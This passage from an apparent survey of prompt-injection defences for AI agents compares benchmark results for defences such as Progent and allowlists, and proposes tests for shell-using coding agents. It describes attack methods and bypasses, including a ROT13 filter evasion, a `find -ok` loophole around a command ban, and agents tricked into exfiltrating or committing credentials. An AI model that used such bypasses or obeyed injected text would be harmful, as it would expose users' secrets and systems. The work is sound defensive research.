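| Attack success, workspace | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
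| Attack success, average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| User tasks completed under attack, average | 45.2% | 27.1% | 25.8% |

Progent clearly reduced the success of the fixed attack, but the 2.6% is much weaker evidence about adaptive attackers. The disguise probably made the text less forceful, so the agent itself obeyed it less often. An attacker who noticed this would go back to the fixed text or keep revising, but the researchers used one handwritten template and did not refine it.

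The weak model also limits the result. In the workspace application, it answered the user's questions and ignored the injections even without a defence, so those zeros don't measure Progent's effect. Excluding that application, the three averages are about 39%, 6% and 4%. Some of the protection may also have come from policies that blocked too much, since the agent completed far fewer tasks with Progent. The defended runs needed about fifteen times as many language model calls per task. Narisetty and colleagues work for LaunchSafe, which is building security tools on the same principle, and they describe the result as preliminary.

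*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* found that attack success depended heavily on which model wrote the attacks. It tested a search in which one language model writes attack texts and another scores the agent's responses. Texts that GPT-5 wrote to work across many tasks succeeded 4.7% of the time against a GPT-5 agent, compared with 0.4% for those written by the smaller GPT-5-mini. A developer who tested only with the smaller model would have underestimated the risk by a factor of about twelve.

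Narisetty and colleagues suggest a gradient attack, which uses the model's internal numbers, as a stronger test of Progent, but it may not be the best choice. On a small open model, the language model search succeeded 45.2% of the time, while a gradient method succeeded 24.1% of the time. Gradient attacks prepared on the small model also succeeded less than 2% of the time against GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

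An adaptive attacker can also miss a weakness by repeating what has already worked. In *AutoPI*, Damianakis and Psounis (2026) have a language model try each of 132 ways to construct an injection, grouped into 34 techniques. Against Qwen3.6-35B, more than 90% of the techniques worked at least once. None of the other attackers they tested succeeded with more than 65% of them.

Damianakis and Psounis also cite a test in which Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted a general adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios after 150 tries. The model resisted in only 36% when the attacker had to use fake conversation turns, a technique the general attacker had evidently not fully exploited. AutoDojo chooses from a short list of strategies, so a defence that withstands it might still fail against a technique not on the list.

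### Why a fixed rule is harder to beat than a filter

To beat a filter, an attacker needs a text that the filter passes and the model obeys, and there are endless ways to word one. A rule on actions works differently. Let G be the set of actions that would achieve the attacker's goal, and A the set that the rule allows. An attack can succeed only if the agent takes an action in

A ∩ G

If the software allows none of the actions that would achieve the attacker's goal, the attack fails, however persuasive the attacker's text is and however often the attacker tries. This holds only if the text cannot change which actions are allowed and the software enforces that limit correctly.

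In *The Framing Gap*, Rahman and Kim (2026) compared the two kinds of check by giving an agent a secret token and a web page written by an attacker. GPT-4o ignored all ten kinds of plainly worded attack, but when the page presented the token as a required checksum or configuration value, the agent sent it every time. Some wordings worked much better than others, but an attacker who tried three versions of the checksum request had about a 96% chance of at least one working.

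A filter that decoded common encodings in outgoing data failed every time against ROT13, a simple letter substitution it did not cover. An allowlist of destinations stopped every attack because it checked only where the data was going. Attackers could fool the model with server names that resembled the trusted host's name, but those names were not on the list.

The allowlist's rule guarantees its perfect score, so the experiment adds little evidence for the allowlist. The set-up was also favourable, since the agent took only one step and had no legitimate reason to send the token anywhere. In a real deployment, an attacker can still get past a rule by exploiting a permitted action, a mistake in the policy or a software flaw.

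Some permitted actions are harmful in themselves. The bug-fixing agent has to change code, so if the attacker wants a back door, A ∩ G always contains at least one action. In the AutoDojo tests with GPT-4o-mini, ROPE stopped every attack in the banking application but only 88.6% of those in Slack. One likely reason is that a message to a legitimate recipient can still contain a harmful link.

A policy can be wrong because a person made a mistake or because an attacker's text influenced it, as can happen with Progent's updates. Labels can also be wrong or missing. Narisetty and colleagues note that the deployed form of FIDES treats data without a label as trusted, so one forgotten label would let an attacker's text authorise an important action. If a person can approve exceptions, the attacker can try to deceive that person instead.

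Rules that have to interpret shell commands often have software flaws. The bug-fixing assistant that Eykholt and colleagues tested allowed the file-search program `find` but banned its `-exec` option, which runs another program. It did not ban `-ok`, which does the same after asking for confirmation, so the testers supplied the answer "y". Until somebody fixes such a flaw, it works whenever the attacker can get the agent to issue the command, whereas persuasive text works some of the time.

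### What the evidence on sandboxes and credential proxies can show

AutoDojo provides very little evidence about sandboxes or credential proxies, because none of its tasks involves a shell. Even AgentDyn's GitHub tasks give the agent specific tools for managing repositories rather than a shell. Those tasks have no test script that could read `/proc` and no proxy between the agent and a real token.

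What people know about those defences comes mostly from vulnerability reports and penetration tests, in which hired or in-house specialists attack a product with its owner's permission. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026), a study of hidden text on GitHub, also cites disclosures by practitioners for its examples of credential theft from coding agents. Each kind of evidence has different limits:

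| Evidence | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark with fixed attacks | Whether a defence stops known texts, and how many tasks it prevents | Whether a new text would work |
| Benchmark with adaptive attacks | The least that an attacker with a stated budget can achieve | That a better attacker would fail |
| Penetration test | How weaknesses combine in a real product | How common those weaknesses are elsewhere |
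| Vulnerability report | That one version of a product had a particular flaw | How many flaws remain |
| Argument from the design | That no text can cause a certain action if the rules and code are correct | Whether the rules and code are correct |

Counting vulnerability reports is a poor way to compare products, because researchers study popular products more closely and rarely publish their failed attempts to escape a sandbox. A product may have no reported flaws because it is secure or because nobody has looked for them.

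Penetration tests can reveal problems that a benchmark's designers did not think to include. Eykholt and colleagues found that the assistant posted detailed public comments about its work, even when an injection had failed. An attacker could therefore practise in their own repository and learn much more from each failure than AutoDojo's attacker does. The testers also hid instructions in a link with no visible text, so a maintainer who read the issue on GitHub would not have seen them. This weakens the development team's argument that a user who tags an issue for the assistant consents to everything it then does.

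The testers had access to the source code, which they say saved time but was not essential. One set of testers examined only two products, which is too few to estimate what share of commercial agents have similar flaws. They also did not measure how often an attack on either product would succeed.

### Testing an agent that has a shell

Some recent benchmarks do cover coding agents. *Defenses & Enablers For Skill Injection Attacks on Terminal Based Agents* (2026) combines 48 harmful instructions with legitimate tasks to make 139 test environments. *CARI* (2026) puts instructions in the output of failed tests, such as an instruction to add an attacker's SSH key to a server. Both defences it evaluates change the system prompt, so they do not limit what a fooled agent can do.

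*MetaPI* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to an adaptive test for a shell agent. Its software converts existing benchmarks of agents' abilities into security tests. It records the agent doing a task, finds text that an outsider could have written, chooses an attack goal, optimises the attack text and runs the result in the original environment. The converted benchmarks include Terminal-Bench, where agents work through a command line.

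MetaPI also defines what counts as an attack when an outsider has a legitimate part in the task. A job applicant may describe their skills in a CV but may not make the hiring decision. By the same rule, someone who files a bug report may say where the program crashes but may not authorise the agent to publish environment variables. This definition makes it possible to test tasks in which the agent has to use a stranger's information.

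Wang and colleagues tested defences on their three converted benchmarks and found that none combined strong security with strong utility. The defences they name (MELON, CaMeL, DRIFT and Meta-SecAlign) affect how the model handles text or which actions the agent may take, so the result does not show how well an operating-system sandbox or a credential proxy would work.

A fair test of the bug-fixing agent would use a complete product with its normal settings. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) recommends that security claims state the model and harness versions, the permissions, the computing budget and the exact trust boundary. Some bug reports should be vague, and some should contain instructions the agent needs to follow. The testers would put fake credentials in environment variables, files and logged-in programs, and one more behind the credential proxy. They would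 also add a private repository that the agent has no reason to publish.

The test should have two parts, because a model that refuses every injection would leave the sandbox untested:

1. **Attack through the bug report.** The attacker writes issues and sees only what a stranger could see, such as public comments, pull requests and traffic to their own server. This measures the risk from the whole system.
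2. **Attack from inside the sandbox.** The attacker runs any program they like in the agent's environment, as if they had already fooled the model. This measures what the sandbox, the network rules and the proxy can stop.

The Flowsh evaluation was similar to the second part because it gave the attacker complete control of the model's output. In both parts, the attackers should know the design, have strong models to help them and try a wide range of techniques. The results should give the success rate after one, ten and a hundred attempts.

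Testers need to design the scoring as carefully as the attack. A program that searches outgoing data for the fake credentials would miss encoded copies. Having the attacker submit the stolen value would be more reliable, because it proves the theft however it happened. Testers also need to check whether the attacker misused credentials held behind the proxy. To score back-door attacks, they could specify the back door in advance, such as a password that opens every account, and run a hidden test for it on the agent's proposed code.

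Testers should also inspect files and repositories after each run. In an example from *INFUSE* (2026), another benchmark, an agent obeyed a fake security audit by copying cloud credentials into a file that Git tracks, then returned to its real task. Nothing had left the machine yet, but the next push to a public repository could have published the credentials. In another example, a language model classified the agent as compromised by an attack, but a check of the files and commits found no damage.

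To find out which defences matter, the testers would repeat the attacks, removing one layer of defence at a time. They would also record completed tasks, approval requests, time and cost for each configuration. If no attack succeeded in 300 independent scenarios, the true success rate for attackers of that strength would probably be below about 1%, because a 1% rate would produce no successes in only about 5% of such tests. A stronger attacker or a new version of the product would require another test.
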